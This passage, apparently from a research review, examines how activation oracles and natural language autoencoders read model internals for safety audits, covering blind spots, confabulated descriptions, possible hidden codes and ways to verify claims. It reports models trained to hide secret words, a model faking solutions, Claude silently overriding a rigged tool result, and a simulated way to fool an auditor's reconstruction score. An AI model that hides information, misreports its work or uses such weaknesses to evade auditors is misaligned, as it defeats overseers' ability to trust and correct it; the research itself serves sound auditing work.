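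Uncertainty about the set-up also makes the fault harder to locate. Bersia and Gaintseva say they follow the original recipe, but their appendix puts the injection at layer 18 instead of after the second layer, and gives a formula with no rescaling. If the appendix is right, layers 18 to 23 are the first to process the target's activations, so a fault there could equally be a failure to extract the word or a failure to report it. Layer 4 would also come before the injection, so a probe there could use only indirect evidence about the target, from the wording of the answer or the number of placeholders. The appendix may be misworded, but the comparison between oracles holds either way because they all used the same set-up.

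### Why training might cause a blind spot

The study does not test why training on a target makes an oracle worse at naming that target's word. One hypothesis is that the oracle learns to ignore a signal that is always present and never useful. Suppose that an activation is the sum of two parts:

activation = x + s

Here x depends on the text the target is reading, and s is a trace of the secret word that appears whatever the text. The oracle's training questions are about the text, so the right answers depend on x and almost never on s. If x is (3, 4) and s is (0, 2), the oracle receives their sum, (3, 6), and training rewards it for answering as though it had received (3, 4). When someone later asks for the secret word, the oracle still discounts s, even though only s carries the word. An oracle trained on another word has learned to discount a different trace, so it can still use this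 one.

Training might even teach the oracle to avoid the word "leaf". If s makes a copy of Qwen more likely to write "leaf", the word will sometimes appear in answers where it doesn't belong, and training will lower its probability.

If this hypothesis is right, the blind spot should be weaker when the trace on ordinary text is faint, and the study's detailed results mostly agree. The logit lens was applied to the average difference between target and original activations while the targets answered unrelated questions. In cooperative targets trained only on the game, it showed clear traces of "leaf", "moon" and "wave", which each ranked among the top 800 tokens. In the targets whose training was half ordinary conversation, none of the five words ranked higher than about 8,000th. The blind spot was also much smaller in those targets, where the base, other-word and same-word oracles scored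 78, 73 and 66 per cent on hints.

"Book" fits the hypothesis less well. The logit lens showed little trace of it on unrelated questions, even in the targets trained on the game alone, yet its same-word oracle scored 45 per cent on hints, against 78 per cent for the others. The trace may exist in a form that the logit lens misses, or the hypothesis may be incomplete.

The evidence suggests that the blind spot does not come from the oracle copying the target's habit of secrecy. According to the appendix, every oracle started from the original Qwen3-8B, so it did not inherit the target's weights, and it trained on the same answers as the base oracle. The strict targets, which refuse most often, also produced a smaller blind spot than the cooperative ones.

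A method that does not read activations offers a partial parallel. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single adapter on many fine-tuned versions of a model, each with a known unusual behaviour, so that each version would describe its own behaviour when asked. They then tested two behaviours that the adapter had never learned to report: giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. A model reported these behaviours 22 and 26 per cent of the time when it acquired them after the adapter's training, but 8 and 10 per cent of the time when they had been present throughout that training.

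Shenoy and colleagues were surprised that the rates did not fall further, because they thought the adapter might treat a behaviour that was always present as normal. The drop fits the hypothesis, but two behaviours provide only modest support. Another of their results shows more directly that training affects what a model reports. When they added many models with harmless roles to the adapter's training, its rate of reporting concerning behaviours in a separate set of models fell from 40.5 to 25.6 per cent. They suspect that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report harmful behaviour.

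### How far the result reaches

The blind spot is well established for cooperative Qwen3-8B targets trained only on a word game, which are unusually easy to read. The original oracles named only 21 per cent of the secret words in their own Taboo test, where 90 per cent of the targets' training data was ordinary chat. A secret that a model has learned among many other things may leave a fainter trace, which would make the secret harder for any oracle to find but might also make the blind spot smaller.

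The effect is much weaker for the strict targets. On hints from strict targets trained on the game alone, the base oracle scored 44 per cent, the other-word oracle 39 per cent and the same-word oracle 37 per cent. The last two scores are too close to show a clear blind spot, and for "wave" the same-word oracle did slightly better than the others. A model that conceals something would probably resemble a strict target more than a cooperative one.

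A secret word is also the same in every conversation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* notes that a model's recognition that it is being tested instead varies from prompt to prompt. If the hypothesis about constant signals is right, an oracle trained on a model that sometimes recognizes tests would be less likely to develop a blind spot for that recognition, because the signal would be missing from some training examples. Nobody has tested this, or whether the effect occurs in larger models or with more complicated secrets such as a hidden goal. Training a reader on a suspect model does not always create a blind spot. An autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from a suspect model did reveal that model's hidden motive.

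### When an oracle finds nothing

If an oracle does not report a concept, an auditor cannot conclude that the activations lack it. When the strict targets trained on the game alone refused a direct demand for the word, even the base oracle never named it. Probes could still tell these targets apart almost perfectly, but the logit lens found little sign of the words. The activations may have held the word in a form that the oracle could not express, or they may have held only traces of each model's fine-tuning.

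An oracle's confidence is not a reliable sign of a blind spot. Bersia and Gaintseva measured confidence using the entropy of each oracle's probabilities over possible words, which is low when the oracle strongly favours a few words. On hints from strict targets, entropy fell from 3.8 for the base oracle to 0.9 for the same-word oracles, which were more confident but no more accurate. On hints from cooperative targets, it rose from 1.9 to 3.1. The other-word oracles changed in the same direction both times, so an auditor could not have used confidence to tell a blind spot from general damage.

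The oracle's word scores are more useful than its answer alone. On hints from the cooperative targets trained only on the game, the same-word oracle typically ranked the missing word second when it was "book", "flag" or "moon", about seventh when it was "wave" and 24th when it was "leaf". An auditor who looked at the oracle's top 25 words would often have seen the secret word, but nothing would have marked it as the right one.

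Where possible, an auditor should use an oracle trained on a version of the model from before the suspect fine-tuning. This helps only if the fine-tuning introduced the secret. If an oracle trained with Karvonen and colleagues' recipe is used on the same model it was trained on, anything that model already hides was present throughout the oracle's training, as "leaf" was for the "leaf" oracle. The standard recipe could therefore produce blind spots of its own, though nobody has measured them.

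Testing the oracle on a planted secret might not expose the problem. Suppose an auditor trains an oracle on a suspect model, then teaches a copy of the model to hide "moon" and checks that the oracle can find it. The "leaf" oracle could pass that test and still fail to report "leaf". For a fairer test, the auditor would have to plant "moon" before training the oracle, so that both secrets were present throughout the training.

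## Checking a description by rebuilding the activation from it

An oracle's answer comes with no test of whether it fits the activation. A natural language autoencoder has a built-in test, in which one model, the verbalizer, describes the activation and a reconstructor tries to rebuild it from that description alone. Comparing the rebuilt activation with the original takes only simple arithmetic, so the test requires no labelled examples or prior knowledge of what the activation means.

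Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic, which has since used it in safety audits. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, treats an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, but an explanation can do that without being true.

### The two models

Both models begin as copies of the target. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt that contains an instruction to describe a vector and one special token as a placeholder. Software replaces that token's initial vector with the activation, so the activation enters before the first layer rather than after the second, as it does in the standard oracle. The software also scales the activation to a fixed length, much greater than an ordinary token vector's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a long vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged until it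 reaches layers that can interpret it. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs.

The reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one that produced the activation. It receives the description inside another fixed prompt, but not the original text. A learned linear adjustment turns the reconstructor's own activation at the last token of that prompt into the rebuilt activation. Training scales activations to length 1 before comparing them, so their magnitude doesn't affect the comparison.

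### Starting from Claude's guesses

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first trained both the verbalizer and the reconstructor on example analyses. They cut off passages of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 write a short analysis of each, listing the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce the analysis from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the analysis.

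One passage, from a history of Korea, breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude wrote that the name of the Joseon dynasty needs completing and that the passage is in the style of a formal chronicle. This is a sensible guess at what a language model would represent at that point, but Claude based it only on the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

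### Reconstruction as the reward

Reinforcement learning comes next. For each activation h, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and the reconstructor turns each one into a rebuilt activation r. The reward for a description is

reward = −|h − r|²

A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and any other scores lower. Training makes higher-scoring descriptions more likely and also adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the same distance between the original and rebuilt activations. A penalty also keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start. In early experiments without a warm start, some verbalizers began producing garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

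Researchers usually report the quality of the reconstructions as the fraction of variance explained. If m is the average activation in the test set, then

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of |h − r|²) / (average of |h − m|²)

The denominator is the error of a system that ignores the description and always guesses m. For example, if h = (0.6, 0.8), r = (0.8, 0.6) and m = (0.8, 0.4), the squared distance from h to r is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, and from h to m it is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. If those were the averages over the whole test set, the fraction of variance explained would be 1 − 0.08/0.20 = 0.6. The warm start alone typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders for Claude models reach 0.6 to 0.8.

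### Identifying an activation without describing it

Chalnev (2026) independently arrived at much the same design in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*. This version reads the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, and its warm start uses an oracle's training questions and the prediction of nearby words instead of Claude's analyses. Chalnev rebuilt 1,000 activations from their descriptions, and 95.7 per cent of the time the nearest original activation was the one that had been described.

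The descriptions were often wrong. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. When the target model had to complete simple sums with two-digit answers, the descriptions never included the correct answer, although a linear probe could read the answer's first digit from the same activations every time.

Wrong descriptions can work this well because the reconstructor trains on whatever the verbalizer writes. If the verbalizer writes "Sarah" and "marbles" whenever a girl gives away things that can be counted, the reconstructor learns to rebuild that general situation from those words, and the wrong name and objects don't make the reconstruction worse. Chalnev points out that, in the extreme case, a verbalizer could reproduce the original prompt word for word, which would make reconstruction trivial and explain nothing. Anthropic's autoencoders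 cannot do this, because their descriptions are shorter than many of the texts they train on, but they sometimes quote whole sentences.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) distinguish between a sentence containing enough information to pick out an activation and a sentence correctly saying what the activation represents. The reward depends only on whether the sentence picks out the activation, so a sentence can earn a high reward without describing the activation correctly.

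### How often the claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured the problem by running the Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary text. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions into separate claims about the text and check each one. The text supported 64 per cent of the claims about themes, 28 per cent about named entities and 24 per cent about finer details. Many of the false claims were close to correct. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text does not mention. Others were further off. In Anthropic's example, a description quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a prompt that contains nothing like it.

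The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat through training. The researchers had some reason to expect it to fall, because the reconstructor relied more on true claims. When they deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim relevant to the text raised it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. But these differences appeared only on average, and the results for individual texts were too noisy for an auditor to use in deciding which claims to believe.

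Repetition is a more practical guide to whether a claim is true. The researchers described each of the last ten tokens of a text and found that claims in the final description were more likely to be true if they had also appeared at earlier tokens. They therefore look for recurring themes and give little weight to a detail that appears once. However, several descriptions can repeat the same mistake, just as an oracle's repeated answers can.

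*NLA Thought Anchors* suggests that incoherent descriptions are another warning sign. In the post's small test on a model's answers, some descriptions broke down into repetition, garbled tokens or blocks of emoji, but only when the target's answer was wrong. These breakdowns might therefore reveal something about the target as well as the reader, though the test is too informal to rely on.

All these figures concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Auditors most want claims about what the target was thinking, which can't be checked against the transcript. Anthropic acknowledges that the same kind of error could affect these claims.

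### A later replication

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on the open models Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. They also tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A judge counted a claim as unsupported if the text before the activation contradicted or did not support it. Unsupported claims made up 76 to 93 per cent of the total for Anthropic's autoencoders and 78 to 84 per cent for the new ones.

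As the new autoencoders trained, their reconstructions improved, but unsupported claims and badly written passages also became more common. Anthropic had found that the rate of false claims stayed flat for its Claude models. The two results need not conflict, since the models, texts and judges all differed, but Anthropic's finding may not hold for an autoencoder for a small open model.

The measure can also count accurate claims as unsupported. Suppose a model has written the first line of a couplet and already represents "rabbit" as the rhyme for the second. A description that mentions the planned rhyme could be accurate even if the word doesn't appear in the preceding text. Lek and colleagues state that they measure whether the text supports a description, not whether the description captures the model's computation. Some unsupported claims may therefore be correct readings of the activation,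 although many are plainly wrong. For example, for a text about a performer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

The problem looks worse if we count descriptions that contain an error instead of counting individual false claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* quotes another study's finding that nearly every description contained a claim that the context directly contradicts. A fairly reliable reader could produce that result. If a description makes ten independent claims and each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent.

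The descriptions were informative despite their errors. A judge who saw only a description from one of the released autoencoders could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96 per cent of the time. Lek and colleagues also tested pairs of similar texts with opposite answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". After the warm start, the judge typically assigned the right answer two to three times as much probability when given the matching description as when given the other text's description. A few hundred rounds of reinforcement learning raised this ratio to between three and eleven. This training made the descriptions more specific to their texts, but it also made their claims less accurate.

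### Tests for hidden codes

A verbalizer and a reconstructor that train together could develop a private code. The description would read as ordinary English, but the reconstructor would rely on details a human reader would overlook, such as the order of the paragraphs or an odd choice of synonym. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by changing the descriptions without changing their meaning. They shuffled the points, paraphrased the text and translated it into French. The fraction of variance explained by the reconstructions fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

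Two other changes, removing contradictory statements and compressing the description to two or three sentences, made the reconstruction worse by a larger amount. Both remove information as well as changing the wording, so a worse reconstruction was to be expected. The researchers conclude that there is little evidence of hidden codes, though they think enough further training would probably produce them.

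These tests cannot detect a code made of false statements. Suppose the verbalizer writes "apple" whenever the text mentions a pear, and the reconstructor has learned to read "apple" as pear. If the description is translated into French, "apple" becomes "pomme", and the reconstructor still reads it as pear. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found codes of this kind in small autoencoders that described stories and market scenes built from fixed templates. Because each template has a known set of slots, Dingeto could check every statement exactly.

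In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one trained without seeing the verbalizer's output. For the slots with codes, the share of statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent. True statements kept their effect, so the drop came from the codes working only between the two models that had trained together, and not from the new reconstructor being worse overall.

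It is unknown whether large autoencoders develop such codes, but swapping the reconstructor is a way to find out. This would require training a second reconstructor on descriptions by a different writer.

### Carthage and the false start

If the reward does not require true statements, Claude's original guesses may strongly influence the finished descriptions. Another group of researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, using Anthropic's released code with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000 and varying only the instructions to Claude. Their normal autoencoder, trained on unaltered guesses, explained 70% of the variance, compared with 75% for Anthropic's.

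They first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every one of Claude's analyses. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its descriptions with it. Within 100 of the roughly 780 rounds of reinforcement learning, the sentence disappeared completely. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation wastes space that could help the reconstructor.

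Next, they had Claude write a love of Carthage into the analysis itself, so that it would be harder to remove. For example, one analysis compared the momentum of a list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". Carthage still appeared in 9 per cent of descriptions after 100 rounds and in 0.6 per cent after 200. At the end, there were two mentions in 1,000 descriptions. Neither expressed affection for Carthage, and one referred to a Carthage College.

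In the last, harsher experiment, Claude had to identify the important features of each text and then write related statements that were entirely false. For an advertisement about Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. Claude sometimes wrote true statements anyway, and it almost always quoted the final words of the text correctly.

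The researchers trained one autoencoder on these analyses. They then ran it and the normal autoencoder on 1,000 new texts and had Claude Opus 4.8 score whether each claim was true of the text. They called this plausibility rather than truth because nobody knows what the target was computing.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
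| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

By the end, the two autoencoders rebuilt activations almost equally well, so reconstruction alone would hardly have distinguished them, but the normal one made about eleven times as many plausible claims. Reinforcement learning moved the false-start autoencoder slightly closer to the truth. It moved the normal one much further from the truth, which agrees with what Lek's group found on the same model.

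### How false descriptions can rebuild an activation

The researchers suggest two explanations. One is that a few true words in the description account for most of the accuracy of the rebuilt activation. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude quoted the end of the text correctly, and the verbalizer learned to do the same. For example, one test passage about strength training breaks off mid-word at "exer". The normal autoencoder described it as marketing for rehabilitation equipment and the false-start one described it as a book on exercise, but both reported that the text ended in "exer".

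An activation depends heavily on its own token, so a description that gets the token right may be enough to rebuild much of the activation. Lin and Chanin (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that the autoencoders Anthropic released for open models happen to write three paragraphs, the last about the token itself. The post *Some observations about NLA explanations* reports that removing the first two paragraphs hurt the reconstruction only a little, while removing the last hurt it a great deal. The false-start researchers also trained an autoencoder on only the last paragraph of Claude's analyses. It reached 0.67 in 540 rounds, close to the normal autoencoder's 0.70.

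The other explanation is that the false claims vary with the text in a regular way. When asked for falsehoods, Claude might tend to write one kind about recipes and another about court cases, and the reconstructor could learn which kind goes with which subject. Dingeto's codes show that a pair of models can learn to use false statements this way, at least in a simple setting.

The evidence for the true-words explanation is more direct, but both explanations could be true. To separate their effects, an experimenter could keep each description's correct quotation of the last token and replace its false claims with those from another text's description. If the reconstruction got much worse, the reconstructor must have been using the false claims, and if it hardly changed, they were contributing little.

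A further experiment suggests that the style of the description matters little to the score. The experimenter first trained one verbalizer on the last 64 tokens of the source text, with no analysis. It learned to write imitations of the source. For a page of paleo diet recipes, it invented a passage about a paleo cookbook. After reinforcement learning it scored 0.67, the same as a normal autoencoder trained for comparison. The experimenter calls the test quick and is not confident in its details.

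### How far these results carry

In the Carthage experiments, training removed an attitude that did not help with reconstruction. This is reassuring for an auditor who worries that a verbalizer will attribute Claude's attitudes to every model it reads. A bias that varied with the text would be harder to remove. For instance, if Claude tended to see deception in certain kinds of conversation, a mention of deception would give the reconstructor information about the conversation, and training might keep it.

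The false-start experiment used one small, fairly old model and little data. A far larger share of the claims from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 autoencoder were plausible, between 24 and 64 per cent depending on the kind of claim, although it explained only 61 per cent of the variance. Different judges scored different texts, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 7.6 per cent for Qwen. Lek and colleagues used one judge throughout, and they also found that the released autoencoders for larger models did better. About 76 per cent of claims were unsupported by the text for the models with 27 and 70 billion parameters, compared with 93 per cent for the one with 7 billion.

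Descriptions also appear to respond to activations in an orderly way. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* combined the activations of single words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and had Anthropic's released verbalizers describe the result. The descriptions named the expected word, here "queen", 80 to 87 per cent of the time and almost never named the subtracted word. The verbalizers had trained only on ordinary activations, so they were not repeating learned answers for these combinations and had evidently learned something general about how directions in an activation correspond to words. But a one-word prompt gives a much clearer signal than a long conversation, where most of the false details appear.

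### Changing the reward

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" is informative because it rules out two of the four directions. But the reconstructor must produce a single activation, and left and right cancel out. Whatever it guesses, its average squared error is 2, the same as with no description, so the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and useful description.

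An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor both the description and a copy of the activation with random noise added. The reconstructor uses the description to help remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" shows that it came from "right", and the verbalizer gets credit for including it. The table gives the percentage of claims that the text did not support.

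| Target model | Anthropic's release | Standard method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none | 81.3 | 72.8 |

The descriptions were better written and about as useful as before for predicting the text and the model's behaviour, but most of their claims still lacked support. The new reward measures how well a description helps to predict the activation, so a false statement that helps can raise it, as it could with the old reward.

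### What a good reconstruction score certifies

A high fraction of variance explained shows that, on average, the descriptions carry enough information for one particular reconstructor to recover most of the direction of the activations. A verbalizer that ignored its input or gave the same vague answer every time could not achieve this. A low score indicates that the description has left a lot out or that the reconstructor cannot use what is there.

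The score is a poor way to compare readers of different models. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder explained a smaller fraction of the variance than the autoencoders for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of the five tests in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked what the descriptions revealed. A score of 0.7 leaves 30 per cent of the variance unexplained. If a hidden motive accounts for a very small part of an activation, leaving it out of the description would barely change the score.

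The reconstruction score also does not show whether any single claim in a description is true. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from descriptions by Anthropic's released Qwen autoencoder and replaced them one at a time with false alternatives. Only about 2 per cent of the replacements made a noticeable difference to the reconstruction. This figure is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. A related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. Paraphrasing a whole description did little harm to the reconstruction, but hiding its content words ruined it, which suggests that the score depends mainly on the general subject. Linear probes also recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than the general subject. The verbalizer may be filling in many details that are not in the activations.

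Someone who wanted to deceive an auditor could choose false words that still give a good reconstruction score. Dingeto simulated this on a small model, Pythia-160M, by replacing a true word in a description with whichever false one scored best. This removed about 87 per cent of the penalty for a false word. A linear probe reads the activation directly, so editing the description cannot change what it reads. But on the ordinary model, the probe separated true words from false ones no better than chance (AUC 0.51). It reached 0.95 only on a version that Dingeto had trained to keep those words easy to read from its activations.

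## Checking an answer against independent evidence

An oracle might answer that the user asked about chemistry and that the model suspected it was being tested. Auditors can check the first claim against the transcript, but nobody has a record of what a model believes or intends, so they can't check the second directly. They can instead look for supporting evidence from other tools or in the training data, or change something and see whether the model behaves as the answer implies. Most of the worked examples come from Anthropic's autoencoders, but the same checks apply to an oracle's answers.

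### Whether error rates carry over

Šekrst and Geld propose using the error rate on claims about the text as a minimum estimate of the error rate on claims about the model's thinking. They concede that a reader may not invent things equally often in both cases.

A description can be right about the model even if it gets some of the text wrong. While Claude was writing a couplet, the description quoted the phrase "white jacket", which was not in the text. It also indicated that Claude would rhyme with "rabbit", and a later experiment supported this.

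A reader can also become more accurate about the text without becoming more accurate about the model. Bazzani and Mossing trained their autoencoders for another 50 rounds with a judge that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The judge ignored claims about the model's inner state because it could not check them. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, but the descriptions were no better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

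Another of their tests was more encouraging. They looked for descriptions indicating that a model had made up a result, such as a mention of "mock license records". When the model had made nothing up, only about 1 per cent of descriptions falsely indicated that it had. So a reader that often invents details about the text may still rarely make a false accusation of this kind. But the low rate of false alarms doesn't show how many real fabrications the reader misses.

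*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested both kinds of claim. For claims about the text, a language model had to pick the true account of a conversation from a list that also included up to eight slightly altered versions. Scores were scaled so that 0 per cent is the model's result when given evidence from another conversation, and 100 per cent is a perfect result. With the transcript, the model scored at least 92 per cent. With autoencoder descriptions, it scored about 12 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 25 per cent for Gemma-3-12B. With an oracle's answers about Gemma, it scored 19 per cent.

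The experiment also tested a claim about the model's processing, namely whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. Running the model again without the hint could settle this. A linear probe could tell from the activations whether the hint had caused the answer. The autoencoder descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors recovered little of this information from them or from the oracle's answers. However, this was a weak test of the oracle, because its only instruction was "Describe this text." and the activations came from a layer it had not been trained on.

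These results give no reliable way to estimate an oracle's error rate on uncheckable claims from its error rate on checkable ones. If an oracle does badly on checkable claims, an auditor has little reason to trust the rest, but a good record on checkable claims would not be enough to justify that trust either.

### Comparing with another tool

During the safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model sometimes ignored a tool's output. In one case, a user asked Claude to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict.

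The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 while reading the problem and later used that answer instead of the tool's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature inside a model contributed to an output. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a few learned directions, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. A feature for "ends with 91" was active while Claude read the problem, and it influenced the final answer more than a feature for "ends in 92" that was active on the tool's output.

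The graph supports the account of where 491 came from, but it does not test another claim in the descriptions. At the token where Claude gave its answer, the descriptions also referred to deception and to something being incorrect. These references did not appear earlier, so the researchers concluded that Claude had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. That conclusion rests on the timing of the autoencoder's descriptions and was not checked with a second tool.

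Feature-based tools also tend to confirm the general subject of a claim better than its details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions agreed strongly with sparse autoencoder features overall, but often made more specific claims than the features could support. For example, a feature for deception would not distinguish a model that is deceiving someone from one that is reading about deception.

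### Searching the training data

When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, the descriptions led researchers to faulty training examples. Before finding those examples, the researchers made two smaller checks. The Russian transcript mentioned vodka, an obvious cue, so they replaced it with champagne, and Claude still answered in Russian. They also examined five transcripts in which Claude had switched languages, each to a different one. In each transcript, the descriptions mentioned the new language well before Claude used it and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

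Because the signal appeared early and persisted, the researchers suspected that the training data contained half-translated examples, with English prompts and foreign-language replies, before they had found any. This is good evidence because the suspicion was specific and a search could have failed to support it.

Even so, finding the data does not prove that it caused the behaviour. The direct test would be to train the model without those examples and see whether the switching stopped. The discovery also does not confirm that Claude believed its users were Russian, because Claude could have learned from the same data to associate certain phrasing with Russian replies without forming any belief about the user.

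### Editing a description and steering the model

An intervention tests whether the information in a description affects what the model does. In the couplet, the first line ends with "grab it", and Claude normally ends the second with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of the activation between the two lines and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations. Subtracting the original description's activation from the edited one's gives a vector that represents the edit. Whatever the descriptions share, including their invented details, largely cancels out.

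They added this vector to Claude's real activation at an adjustable strength, scaling it in the same way as an oracle's injected activations. At high enough strength, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited description changed the rhyme in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning, but not in Opus 4.6. The plan may therefore be spread over several tokens in Opus, or matter most at another layer.

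Adding a "mouse" direction might make a model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it had a plan to change. A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Claude for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number. They edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, then steered Claude with the difference between the two versions. Claude gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than with a random vector. The edit replaced only words about reward, so it could not have worked by promoting particular numbers. But the behaviour was brittle, and the result did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

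Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured Claude's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so Claude may respond to it as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The experiment would then show that the altered state affects Claude's choice, but not whether that state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

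Šekrst and Geld suggest making such tests routine. An auditor would edit one claim in a description and see whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it stays the same, the auditor marks the claim unverified. Otherwise, the auditor steers the model with the difference between the two rebuilt activations. An oracle has no reconstructor, so its user would have to get the steering vector another way, for instance by subtracting the activations for two prompts that differ in the relevant respect.

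### Predicting how the readings should move

An auditor who cannot observe a model's belief may still know what should strengthen or weaken it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this approach to test whether autoencoder descriptions detect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. As in the blackmail test, they counted a response from Opus 4.6 as showing awareness if any of 50 sampled descriptions referred to a test. An automated grader judged the descriptions. It was meant to ignore those that only noted a format, such as a chemistry exam question, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions.

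The researchers used three ways to vary how likely Claude was to believe it was being tested. First, they compared 16 safety and capability evaluations with real use. Among 50 transcripts from Anthropic staff using Claude to write code, the method flagged two, or 4 per cent, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated 4 per cent as roughly the rate to expect when nobody is testing the model. Ten of the 16 evaluations had rates above 5 per cent, and in seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned being tested.

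Anthropic reports a rate of 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, 16 per cent on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, and below 1 per cent in ordinary conversations on claude.ai. These gaps are large, but the noise floor is uncertain. With two cases out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 per cent, so a rate of 6 per cent on an evaluation is not clearly above the noise floor.

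The second change was to steer Claude. The researchers took the activations for a prompt that said Claude was being tested, subtracted those for a matching control prompt, and then added or subtracted the resulting vector at every layer. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector raised measured awareness of being tested, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. This happened even on two sets of exam-style questions where Claude never mentioned a test.

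Third, they had Claude rewrite the user prompts from 11 evaluations to be more realistic. One formal chemistry question became a message from someone who had "just synthesized" a compound and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

The readings moved in the predicted direction each time, which would be unlikely if the verbalizer were inventing mentions of tests at random. But Šekrst and Geld point out that an internal state other than a belief could have produced the same changes. Evaluation prompts tend to be more artificial than real ones, so a state that responded only to artificiality or benchmark formatting would also weaken when the prompts became more realistic.

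The steering result is harder to attribute to formatting, because the steering vector came from prompts that differed in whether they mentioned testing. But if the verbalizer read the steered activations, the researchers had put the idea of a test into its input, and it may have reported that idea regardless of what Claude believed.

### Why the rates are only relative

The rate on this measure depends on how many tokens the researchers read, so a rate of 20 per cent does not mean that Claude believed it was in a test 20 per cent of the time. If each reading has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of mentioning a test, the expected rate for the same model is about 22 per cent with 50 readings and 39 per cent with 100. The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it detected less than Claude had stated openly.

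Using the same number of tokens and the same grader on both sides of a comparison avoids much of this difficulty, because the arbitrary choices then affect both rates. The safest comparison is between two versions of the same evaluation, such as the original and realistic prompts. Comparing different evaluations is riskier, since 50 tokens cover most of a short answer but only a small part of a long one.

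Asking Claude afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation would take much less compute, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer the autoencoder. Claude might not answer honestly, and with the whole transcript available, it might reach a conclusion it had not reached while responding. They speculate that the verbalizer has less opportunity to draw new conclusions because it receives one activation at a time.

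### Linear probes as a comparison

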